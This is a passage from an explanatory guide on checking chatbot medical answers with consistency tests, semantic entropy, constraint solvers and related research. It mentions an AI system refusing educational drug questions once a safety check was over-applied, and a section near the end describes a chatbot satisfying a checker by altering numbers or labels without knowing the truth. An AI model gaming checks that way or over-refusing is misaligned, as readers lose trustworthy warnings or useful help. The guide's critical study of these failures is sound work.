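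Labels are also an imperfect check because they differ between countries and products. A dose allowed on a British paracetamol packet can exceed the limit on an American bottle. Doctors also sometimes depart from the label on purpose. If a chatbot's answer conflicts with a prescription, the patient should call the pharmacist or prescriber before changing anything, because suddenly stopping some drugs, such as metoprolol, is dangerous.

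A pharmacist can check the advice much more thoroughly when given the exact product name, the dose and times, the patient's age and weight, any kidney problems or pregnancy, and a list of everything else the patient takes. Showing the pharmacist the chatbot's original wording also helps, since a summary may leave out the word that makes the dose wrong.

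## Comparing answers to repeated and related questions

The claim "Caffeine has a half-life of about 5 hours" contains only one number and nothing to compare it with, so none of the checks described so far can resolve it. But a reader can ask the chatbot the same question again, or ask a second question whose answer depends on the first answer, and see whether the numbers are consistent.

### Finding errors without an answer key

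*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) states this idea generally. Whenever some questions satisfy a relation P, their true answers must satisfy a relation Q. If a model's answers to such questions break Q, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true answers. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage has made a mistake.

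Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and have long used it on programs whose correct output they don't know. Fluri and his co-authors mostly chose relations that always hold, which makes the checks sound but limits their coverage.

The researchers tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. People can't judge whether its evaluation of a position is right, but even a beginner can see when two positions are equivalent. If there are no pawns on the board and castling isn't possible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%, or about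 180 positions.

Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A testing algorithm that kept modifying the worst positions found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling, though fewer small ones. Someone who tries a few linked questions on a chatbot is sampling almost at random and could easily miss a rare but severe error.

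Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast events. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of pairs. Telling GPT-4 to consider both versions together reduced this to 2.9%. But the share of questions with differences this large between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so improving one relation didn't make the model more consistent overall.

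### Newer models

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting test to ten relations. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, still did badly. For 58% of questions from prediction websites, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

Violations of some rules tracked forecasting error much more closely than violations of others. Across the models, the correlation was 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities but only 0.14 for a rule about "A or B". Adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks.

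By 2026 the best models did much better, but they still contradicted themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) used 350 logic questions, each written in five versions. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. Double negatives caused many of the failures, and the passive voice caused few. More reasoning helped with stacked negatives but made GPT-5.4 answer "cannot be determined" to many answerable questions about "all" and "some". Simple follow-up questions are therefore better, because a question like "Is it not the case that this dose is unsafe?" may cause an error that the original question didn't.

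*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models' overall probabilities equal the weighted average of the probabilities they give for each group. The same rule applies to medical risks. If 30% of patients have poor kidney function, and a drug causes a side effect in 20% of them and 5% of everyone else, the overall risk must be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. Potash asked the models for the overall probability and each of its parts in separate conversations, on subjects such as machine faults and the reliability of news sources.

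The direct answer differed from the one calculated from the parts by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on most of the problems that stated every number. The gaps were larger when the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers or combine several uncertain claims.

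In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts were associated with larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the two answers disagreed, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually further from the truth, but for Haiku the calculated answer was more often the less accurate one. A reader who finds a gap therefore can't assume that the calculated answer is better.

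### Linked questions about medicines

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for the half-life of caffeine and gets "5 hours". In a new chat, the reader asks how long the body takes to get rid of all but 3% of it, and gets "about 12 hours". Falling to 3% takes log₂(1/0.03) = 5.06 half-lives, so:

- With a half-life of 5 hours, it should take 5.06 × 5 = 25.3 hours.
- After 12 hours, which is 2.4 half-lives, 19% would remain.
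- For 12 hours to be right, the half-life would have to be 12 ÷ 5.06 = 2.4 hours.

Rounding can't explain the conflict, because even if "5 hours" means a half-life of 4.5 hours, the wait is 22.8 hours. But the two answers might describe different people. Smoking can nearly halve the half-life of caffeine, so 12 hours could be right for some smokers. Both questions should therefore specify the same person, such as a healthy adult who doesn't smoke.

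The new chat matters because a model that has its earlier answer in the conversation may calculate the next one from it, so the two will agree even if both are wrong. Asking the questions again in reverse order, in a separate chat, can expose this. For example, a chatbot asked for the half-life first might give 5 hours, then a waiting time of 25 hours. If it is asked for the waiting time first, it might give 12 hours, then a half-life of 2.4 hours. Both chats pass the check because the waiting time is five times the half-life in each, but their answers contradict each other.

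Asking each question several times also helps. If the half-lives are 4, 5 and 6 hours and the waiting times are 20, 25 and 30, the answers vary but centre on the right relation, a wait of five half-lives. If the chatbot says 5 and 12 every time, more repetition won't remove the mismatch. Potash found both patterns. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, while much more of Gemini's remained however the question was worded.

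Other pairs of questions work in the same way:

| Question | Linked question | Relation | Possible exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the total exposure (AUC) after 200 mg? | And after 400 mg? | It doubles | Drugs with saturable removal or absorption |
| What is the half-life? | When will 3% remain? | 5.06 half-lives | The answer includes a metabolite |
| What is the dose for a child of 12 kg? | And for a child of 26.5 lb? | The same dose | Rounding |
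| What does a fasting glucose of 104 mg/dL mean? | And one of 5.8 mmol/L? | The same meaning | Different guidelines |
| Can I take drug A with drug B? | Can I take drug B with drug A? | The same answer | The order of taking them matters |

Doubling the dose of phenytoin more than doubles exposure to it, because the body's ability to remove the drug can saturate. Doubling the dose of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, less than doubles exposure, because the gut absorbs a smaller fraction of a larger dose. Diazepam (Valium) has a half-life of up to 48 hours, so 3% should remain after about 10 days. But the body turns it into another active drug with a half-life of up to 100 hours, so "three weeks" could be a correct answer to a loosely worded question.

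Changing the units in a question can change the guideline a chatbot uses. The American Diabetes Association counts a fasting glucose of 104 mg/dL as prediabetes because its range starts at 100. The World Health Organization's range starts at 110 mg/dL, or 6.1 mmol/L. A chatbot that used the American limit for values in mg/dL and the WHO limit for values in mmol/L would give different answers for the same glucose level, each correct under the guideline it applied.

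Ambiguous language causes false alarms too. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, which checked relations such as "rewording the input shouldn't change the output". On average, 18% of the tests failed, but some failures were false positives, which are hard to avoid because two wordings can differ slightly in meaning.

Relations based on clinical knowledge are weaker still. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) checked three programs that predict heart disease from a patient's data. One relation required the prediction to stay the same when the researchers swapped the patient's sex, and the programs broke it for 28% to 87% of the 61 test patients. Many of those violations may be correct behaviour, because heart disease risk differs between men and women. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the relations.

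Wu and colleagues also planted an error by reversing the sign of every blood pressure. This made every value impossible, so the blood pressure check couldn't run on any patient. The researchers recorded a violation rate of 0% and noted that this didn't mean the program had passed. The 31 to 67 percentage-point "shift" in their abstract therefore compares a real violation rate with the 0% from a check that never ran, and that 0% would be better described as "unresolved".

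### Asking the same question many times

The simplest relation is that the same question should get the same answer. In the antibiotic test described earlier, one chatbot's highest daily dose was up to 11 times its lowest. Several methods score this kind of variation.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method that needs no outside database. The model answers the same prompt 20 more times, and the program compares each sentence of the original answer with the new ones. A sentence that few of them support gets a high inconsistency score. The researchers tested the method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, in which about 73% of the sentences contained errors. They measured how often flagged sentences were wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. *SelfCheckGPT* scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for random flagging. It was less reliable at identifying correct sentences,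 scoring 67.1, compared with 27 for random selection.

Comparing sentences word for word would treat "500 mg" and "half a gram" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this by comparing meanings:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. A language model groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
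3. The program calculates the entropy, −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3, its maximum, if all ten differ in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

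Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on wording alone. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied the method to 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the researchers discarded the questions whose answers had high entropy. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. For GPT-4.1, the abstract reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8%, but the model's results on the two image sets combine to 68.3%, which matches the reported gain of 13.5 points.

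The percentages in the paper are enough to reconstruct how many errors the filter caught:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers before filtering | 341 | 319 |
| Wrong answers the filter removed | 262 (77%) | 161 (50%) |
| Wrong answers that passed | 79 | 158 |
| Right answers the filter removed | 110 | 46 |

The filter was therefore useful but far from sound. About 30% of the GPT-4o answers it removed were correct. It also passed some questions on which the model's answers clearly disagreed. The researchers set the entropy limit at 0.3, using base-10 logarithms, so a question would have passed even if nine answers recommended one dose and six recommended another, which gives an entropy of 0.29.

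With GPT-4o, the procedure cost about 72 cents per question. Most of that went to the 210 checks needed to compare the 15 answers with one another. Comparing 15 numerical doses would need only ordinary arithmetic once a program had extracted them.

### When a model repeats the same falsehood

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't designed for consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. In the radiology study, GPT-4.1 answered 31 of the questions about abnormalities consistently enough to pass the stricter limit, but only 3 of those answers were right. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports the same problem on difficult clinical questions, where o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models were overconfident when confidence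 was measured by how well their repeated answers agreed.

Better models may repeat their mistakes more often. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the US law school entrance exam, with five answers per question. On an official test of 77 questions, the leading models made few errors, and when they did, they gave the same wrong answer all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, however, taking the majority answer corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 errors, so repetition still exposed many of that model's mistakes.

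Rewording a question sometimes exposes an error that repeating it does not. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that kept answering that 3691 was not a prime number, usually on the grounds that it was "divisible by 7 and 13". When asked whether 3691 could be divided only by 1 and itself, the model correctly answered yes. The paper's method compares answers across rewordings and across models. In separating true from false answers, it had AUROC scores of 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes-or-no questions, where 50% is chance. On open-ended questions, which are more like requests for medical advice, the scores were 88.0% and 77.2%.

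In this case, using a calculator would have been faster than rewording the question. Dividing 3691 by 7 gives 527.3, so the model's explanation was false no matter how often the model repeated it. Checking an answer against a known relation from outside the conversation can catch a consistent error, provided the answer contains something to test.

*Trustworthy Molecular AI* (Cook and Masala, 2026) shows what such an outside check adds. Cook and Masala had three language models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. They scored the grammar of the descriptions, looked up the technical terms in a drug database, and used chemistry software to compare the claims with each compound's structure. LLaMA 3.1 got a perfect grammar score for a description that mistook acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, for formaldehyde. TxGemma, a model built for drug research, identified the compound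 correctly but scored 0.81 for grammar.

Only some chemical relations would catch this mistake. Acetic acid (C₂H₄O₂) has exactly twice as many atoms of each element as formaldehyde (CH₂O), so both have the same percentages of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen by weight. Checking those percentages would miss the error, but checking the molecular weight would catch it, because a molecule of acetic acid weighs 60 atomic mass units and one of formaldehyde weighs 30.

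Cook and Masala also write that models can consistently make chemically impossible claims and pass a method like SelfCheckGPT. That is plausible, but they didn't run SelfCheckGPT. They generated descriptions with 54 combinations of models, settings and prompts, so they could have counted how often LLaMA called acetic acid formaldehyde. Comparing repeated answers would probably have caught the error if LLaMA made it only once, but would have missed it if LLaMA made it every time. Their results show that fluent text can be chemically wrong, but the radiology study is better evidence that consistent text can be wrong too.

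Linked questions have the same weakness, because a model that has learned the wrong half-life can calculate a waiting time that fits it.

### What disagreement between models proves

Asking a different model helps if it doesn't share the first one's mistake. If two chatbots give incompatible answers to the same precise question, at least one is wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that both may be wrong, and that agreement between them doesn't prove their answers are correct.

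The number of disagreements between two chatbots sets a minimum number of errors. Suppose they answer 20 yes-or-no questions about whether particular drugs are safe together, and disagree on 6. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 6, so at least one of them made 3 or more mistakes and can't be more than 85% accurate on the 20 questions. They could both be right or both be wrong on any of the other 14.

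Corrada-Emmanuel shows that the totals of each grader's answers can be enough to prove that at least one grader did poorly, without matching up individual answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human experts each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one or called it a tie. GPT-4 called only 3 pairs a tie. If 8 pairs were really ties, it can't have recognised more than 3 of them, or 38%. Since the true number of ties is unknown, the method tries every possible answer key. Whichever key was correct, at least one of the two graders must have scored below about 46% on at least one kind of answer. GPT-4's actual score on ties was about 14%, so the proof was valid but greatly understated the problem.

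A majority vote relies on the models' errors being largely independent, which logic alone can't establish. If three models each independently get a question wrong 10% of the time, at least two will be wrong 2.8% of the time. But if all three learned the same misprinted half-life from the same web page, they will agree on it and outvote a fourth model that has the right number.

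## Automating the checks

A computer can do the arithmetic behind these checks in milliseconds. It is harder to turn an answer's sentences into numbers and conditions, and to recognise when a rule doesn't apply.

### From an answer to a result

A checker that returns a flag, a pass or "unresolved" could work in six steps:

1. A language model reads the answer and makes a record for each number, with its quantity, value, unit, conditions and exact wording. If the answer leaves something out, the field stays empty.
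2. The program converts all times to hours and all doses to milligrams, replaces brand names with ingredients, and turns each rounded value into a range. "About 6 hours" becomes 5.5 to 6.5 hours.
3. It selects the rules that apply. Each rule has a list of conditions, and the program uses the rule only if the answer or a table of drug facts confirms all of them.
4. It tests each selected rule, and reports a violation only if no values within the ranges satisfy the rule.
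5. It returns a result for each rule. One flag is enough to flag the whole answer, but one pass says little about the rest of it, so the program also lists what it tested and what it couldn't.
6. For each flag, it shows the smallest set of statements that can't all be true, in the answer's own words.

Applying a rule too widely can do as much harm as leaving it out. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system with a drug safety check for writing tasks, such as translating a patient leaflet. When the developers applied the check to every task, the score on a 50-question sample fell by 13.8 percentage points because the system refused to answer educational questions that merely mentioned drugs.

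The limit on the time of the peak, derived earlier, looks like this as a rule with conditions:

```
IF    the drug is taken by mouth
AND   the product releases it immediately
AND   both numbers describe the drug itself, not a metabolite
AND   the half-life is the terminal one for this product
AND   the time to peak counts from a single dose
AND   the drug does not return to the gut in bile
THEN  time to peak ≤ 1.44 × half-life
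```

Answers rarely mention bile, so the program has to look up that condition. The following table applies the rule to the invented answer about an ordinary tablet and to a correct statement of the figures on Concerta's label. It assumes the program has confirmed every condition except the type of release.

| | Ordinary tablet | Concerta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated time to peak | 6 hours | 6.8 hours |
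| Stated half-life | 2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Release | Immediate | Extended |
| Earliest peak after rounding | 5.5 hours | Not needed |
| Latest peak allowed | 1.44 × 2.5 = 3.6 hours | The rule doesn't apply |
| Result | Flag | Unresolved |

The ordinary tablet's violation is also well outside the 20% margin suggested earlier for differences between studies.

The program has to get Concerta's release type from a product table. If it treated an empty field as "immediate", it would calculate a limit of 5.1 hours and flag a correct statement.

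### What a constraint solver does

A constraint solver is useful when an answer contains many statements, some of them ranges and some incomplete. Simple checks, such as comparing 5.5 with 3.6, don't need one. The solver searches for values that make all the statements and rules true at once. It returns "satisfiable" and an example if it finds such values, or "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exist.

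For the ordinary tablet, the solver's input would be:

```
release = immediate
5.5 ≤ peak ≤ 6.5
1.5 ≤ half-life ≤ 2.5
if release = immediate, then peak ≤ 1.44 × half-life
```

The solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result covers every combination of values in the two ranges, because the solver works with the inequalities themselves instead of trying numbers one at a time. Z3, a free solver that many research systems use, handles rules like this one easily. It has little support for logarithms, so the program would calculate the three-number formula for Tmax directly.

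If the first line is missing, the result changes to "satisfiable", because the remaining statements are consistent if the release is extended. A program that checks only for satisfiability would wrongly report this as a pass. To avoid that, the program can run the solver again to check whether the release could be anything other than immediate. If it could, the statements don't establish that the rule applies, and the result is "unresolved".

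The same problem arises in software that matches patients to clinical trials. Suppose a trial accepts only adults and the patient's record doesn't give an age. The solver can assign any age from 18 up, so it finds the patient eligible. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by having a language model infer missing facts from hints in the text. For instance, if the record says a man walks independently and does his own shopping, the model can infer that he isn't mostly confined to bed.

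Qu and colleagues tested three language models on 600 pairs of patients and trials, 200 from each of three years. On the 2023 pairs, average accuracy was 58.0% when the models decided alone, 74.3% with Z3, and 75.7% with Z3 and the inferred facts. But on the 2021 pairs, the inferred facts lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 69.1%. A program that checks medical advice can avoid this risk by asking the reader for missing facts instead of inferring them. Qu and colleagues also recommend that their system abstain or refer the case to a person when the evidence is incomplete.

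### Finding the statements that conflict

When statements conflict, a solver can return an "unsat core", a subset of them that can't all be true. The core may include statements unrelated to the conflict. To remove these, the program can drop one statement at a time and run the solver again, leaving the statement out if the rest still conflict.

In the ibuprofen answer for a 12 kg boy, the dose was 120 mg but the volume of liquid contained 240 mg. The answer had seven numbers, and they contain three separate conflicts:

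- 120 mg per dose, 12 mL per dose, 20 mg/mL
- 10 mg/kg, 12 kg, 12 mL per dose, 20 mg/mL
- 360 mg a day, a dose every 8 hours, 12 mL per dose, 20 mg/mL

Removing any one statement from a set makes that set consistent. The first set is the smallest and the easiest to show to a reader. The second set would expose the error even if the answer had never mentioned 120 mg, because the solver can combine the weight and volume rules.

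Only the volume and the strength appear in all three sets. Changing the volume to 6 mL or the strength to 10 mg/mL would remove every conflict, while changing the dose to 240 mg would leave two of them. The volume and the strength are therefore the first things to check, but this doesn't prove that either is wrong. The chatbot probably calculated both 120 mg and 360 mg from the 10 mg/kg figure. If that figure were wrong, both amounts would be wrong too, so the agreement among the three is weak evidence that they are right.

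The program should include its own assumptions among the statements it checks. If a conflict depends on the assumption that a tablet releases its drug immediately, "immediate release (assumed)" will appear among the conflicting statements, and the reader can correct it.

### The closest existing systems

Researchers have built systems that do most of these steps, but they didn't test the four closest ones on a chatbot's medical advice.

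The most general system is RvLLM (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). An expert writes rules in a simple formal language and explains each term in plain English. A language model marks each term as true, false or unknown based on the text, and a program then applies the rules. If the rules imply a new claim, the program queries the model under test about it. For example, if that model's output states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, the program multiplies both numbers by ten and queries the model on whether 151.2 is greater than 152.

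One test used 304 short scenarios and the regulations of Singapore's railways. A researcher took three days to turn 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. Adding the rules to 13 language models raised the share of violations they caught by 16 to 50 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 37.0% to 87.2%. But with the rules it also wrongly flagged four of the about two dozen harmless scenarios (17.4%), up from none. The other tests used 100 comparisons of numbers and 40 inequalities from school exams.

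*MedRule-KG* (Su, 2025) uses three rules to decide whether two drugs are safe together. The pair is unsafe if one drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the other, or if both can disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval. Otherwise it counts as safe. On 90 drug pairs based on FDA tables, a language model was right 76.7% of the time on its own and 90.0% when its prompt included the facts and rules. A program then corrected every answer that broke a rule, which raised the score to 100%.

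That perfect score is not evidence of safety, because Su used the same three rules to determine the right answers. The corrector would also turn random guesses into a perfect score. Real drug pairs are less clear-cut, since doctors can often combine two interacting drugs by lowering a dose. The 90.0% accuracy is also doubtful, because the paper reports 12 false positives at that stage, which would make the accuracy at most 86.7%.

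VERIMED checks the written requirements for medical devices. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into rules for Z3. They then wrote a version of each requirement with a changed limit, a weaker trigger or the wrong action, and put these into the set one at a time.

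All 64 altered sets were still consistent. One original requirement was for a disconnection and an alarm if the dialysis fluid falls below 33 °C, and the altered version required the opposite. Z3 treats a set of if-then rules as consistent if they can all hold in at least one situation, and at a normal temperature neither version requires anything. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 changes, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the original, and someone reading a chatbot's answer has no correct original to compare it with.

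In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) looked for conflicts between recommendations in 12 Chinese clinical guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which treat diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Language model agents translated the recommendations into rules, and Z3 compared the rules in pairs.

Most of the conflicts affected only patients with more than one condition. For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with diabetes and reduced kidney function, and another forbids it for people with symptoms of low blood pressure. A patient who fits both rules gets opposite advice. Such pairs make up 2,442, or 94%, of the conflicts in the paper's table, although the abstract gives 90.6%. Many of them aren't errors, because doctors normally let a warning against a drug override a recommendation for it.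 A program that checks advice would need a rule for such priorities, or it would flag a lot of sound advice.

On a test set of 226 pairs of rules, 97 of them in conflict, the system found about 90% of the conflicts and GPT-5 found 19%. Their F1 scores were 0.861 and 0.298. The comparison favours the system because Xie and Du built the test set from the system's own output, which experts then corrected. The test set would therefore leave out any conflict that the system had missed entirely.

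A fifth system, described in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), has checked real medical output from AI. It used a solver to test whether the diagnoses in AI-written radiology reports follow from the reports' own findings. This made the diagnoses more precise, but a few more correct ones were missed. Such reports are read by doctors rather than patients, and the method tests the logic of a diagnosis, not the numbers in medical advice.

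### How translation goes wrong

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) warns that a solver "checks only the artifact it receives". If the program has misread a sentence, the solver can return a valid proof about a claim that the answer doesn't contain.

Xie and Du measured how often this happens with medical text. An expert compared 565 translated rules with the guidelines and found about a fifth of them wrong. The expert rejected a rule if any part of its meaning differed from the original.

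| What went wrong | Cases | A similar mistake with drug advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule lost its context, such as the disease in a section heading | 63 | The program misses the heading "Extended-release tablets" |
| It named the wrong drug or other item | 23 | Metoprolol succinate becomes metoprolol tartrate |
| It invented or omitted a condition, or reversed a comparison | 14 | "At least 6 hours apart" becomes "at most 6 hours apart" |
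| It changed the strength or direction of the advice | 9 | "Usually avoid" becomes "never take" |

These cases add up to 109, although the paper gives a total of 111.

Comparing two rules requires both translations to be right. If a fifth of the translations are wrong and the errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time. The system still found about 90% of the conflicts without human corrections, so many of the errors probably didn't affect the comparison.

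Software requirements show a similar pattern. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). In another 29 cases the statement was malformed, and in 23 the translated rule could accept something the requirement forbids.

How often a checker misses errors depends heavily on the model that reads the text. In RvLLM's test on inequalities, one small model gave 23 wrong solutions, and 15 of them broke one of the expert's three rules. With the same rules and solutions, the system caught 12 when DeepSeek-V3 read the text, but only 5 when a smaller Qwen model did.

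Losing context can cause both false alarms and missed errors. If the program misses the words "extended-release" and assumes an ordinary tablet, it wrongly flags a possible claim as impossible. If it misses the words "ordinary tablet", it never applies the limit for ordinary tablets and marks an impossible claim "unresolved".

No program can fully confirm that a translation is right because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains, only the person who wrote the text knows what it was meant to say. But a program can look for signs of a problem. VERIMED translates each requirement five times and uses Z3 to check whether the versions are equivalent. For 12 of the 64 dialysis requirements, they weren't. One pair of requirements set different limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL per minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at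 exactly 200. Dosing tables with bands such as "10 to 20 kg" and "20 to 30 kg" have the same defect, because a 20 kg child could get either dose.

VERIMED also turns its rules back into English, translates that English into new rules and compares the two sets. All 64 requirements passed this test. The test reveals translations that change from one pass to the next, but it can miss a mistake that stays the same. For example, if the program misreads "peaks within 6 hours" as "peaks at 6 hours", the English version will also be "peaks at 6 hours", and translating it again will produce the same wrong rule. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that a translation can pass such tests and still miss part of the intended meaning. Showing the original sentence beside the program's interpretation gives the reader a chance to notice the difference.

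### Can a language model do the checking itself?

A simpler design would skip the rules and ask a language model whether an answer makes sense. GPT-5's score of 19% on the guideline conflicts is discouraging, but that model is more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

A model can also reach the right verdict without checking anything. *MedGuardBench* (2026) contains 5,001 scenarios about 87 common medicines, in which the right answer depends on the patient. Ibuprofen, for instance, suits a healthy adult but is dangerous for someone who takes warfarin. Removing the patient's details barely changed the models' accuracy. Medical models such as MedGemma evidently had information about the drugs but made little use of the patient's details.

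Models don't reliably catch impossible numbers either. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, audited 15 models and found that physically impossible patient measurements often led them to wrong answers on questions they had previously answered correctly. A fixed rule about which values are possible would catch every such measurement that the program read correctly.

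Even a model that notices an error may not be able to fix it. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT a correct student report on a chemistry experiment and five versions with a planted error. In one, the student had supposedly started with 2.75 *litres* of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT at first accepted this. With so much cyclohexene, the other ingredient, hydrogen peroxide, would run out first, so ChatGPT calculated a yield of 51.2% on that basis and praised the product's purity.

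When asked to look again, ChatGPT identified the unit error but still treated the peroxide as the reactant that would run out first, and it kept its yield of 51.2%. But 2.75 millilitres is about 0.0271 moles of cyclohexene, and there was enough peroxide to react with 0.0294 moles. The cyclohexene would therefore run out first, and the correct yield is 55.5%. A reader who saw ChatGPT find the mistake would have had little reason to doubt the yield it then gave.

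ChatGPT found three of the five planted errors at first and all five when asked to recheck. Rechecking also led it to question the correct report, though it kept the right yield. The study used one run per version and an unidentified model, so it can't show how common these results are. Something similar may happen in medicine. *MDIA* cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which a model detected every clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9%.

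Language models are still the best available tool for reading ordinary sentences. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) therefore combines them with rules to handle free text, and uses fixed rules alone for everything that rules can decide. This design makes arithmetic errors easy to trace, but misreadings are still possible.

### Rewriting until the answer passes

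A checker can send a flagged answer back to the chatbot with the reason for the flag, and repeat this until the answer passes. This worked well in VERIMED, where Claude answered 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation, with up to five attempts to repair each rejected answer. Claude got 55.4% right without feedback, 80.0% when told which requirements it had broken, and 98.5% when also given a counterexample, a specific situation in which its answer would break the requirements.

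In that test, "right" meant that the translated requirements logically implied the answer, and the same verifier provided both the feedback and the scores. This is reasonable for a dialysis machine, because its requirements define what it should do, assuming the translation is correct. But the rules in a medical checker don't determine a drug's half-life. They only exclude some combinations of numbers, so a model can satisfy them with any combination that remains.

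Suppose the answer with the 6-hour peak and the 2-hour half-life goes back to the chatbot. The chatbot could make the answer pass by changing the half-life to 5 hours or the peak to 2 hours. It could also call the tablet "extended-release" or leave out the half-life, either of which would change the flag to "unresolved". None of these changes requires any knowledge of the drug. If the true values are a peak at 1 hour and a half-life of 2 hours, only changing the peak to 2 hours brings the answer closer to the truth, and the peak is still wrong.

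A corrector that makes the smallest possible edit has the same weakness. *MedRule-KG* (Su, 2026), a later paper on the same system, describes one that looks for the smallest change to the text that satisfies every rule, such as adding a warning or rewording a dose. But changing "2 hours" to "5 hours" takes one character, and so does changing "6 hours" to "2 hours", so the length of an edit doesn't show which number is true.

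Automatically rewriting flagged answers can also make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a false number, and a check that never flags a correct answer catches 6 of them. Of the 94 answers that pass, 4 (4.3%) are wrong. A model then rewrites the 6 flagged answers until they pass, and gets 3 of them right. Now all 100 answers pass and 7% of them are wrong. The number of wrong answers has fallen from 10 to 7, but readers used to be warned about 6 of the 10, and now they get no warnings.

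It is safer to take the correction from outside the conversation. The program can look up both numbers on the official label for that exact product, replace whatever is wrong, and run the check again. The check then tests whether the program read the label correctly, rather than how well the chatbot can satisfy a rule. Some evidence suggests that outside information helps. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that looks up medical evidence while judging an answer. The verifier did substantially better than earlier methods on four medical reasoning tests.

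The source has to be independent of the original answer. If the chatbot took a drug's half-life from a health website, finding the same number on that website confirms only that the chatbot copied it correctly. The program should keep the original answer and show what it changed and where the new number came from. If it can't find a suitable source, it should leave the flag in place and tell the reader which statements conflict.

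## Measuring what the checks catch and acting on the result

A checker that works as designed is still of little use if few harmful answers contain anything it can test. Its value depends on which errors chatbots make and on what readers do after it flags or passes an answer.

### Four kinds of harmful error

| Kind of error | Example | What can expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers that conflict | "120 mg, or 12 mL" of a liquid with 20 mg per mL | An invariant |
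| Numbers that agree but are wrong | Methotrexate for arthritis, "10 mg a day, 70 mg a week" | A reference limit or the official label |
| False statements without numbers | "Sodium bromide can replace table salt" | A drug database or a pharmacist |
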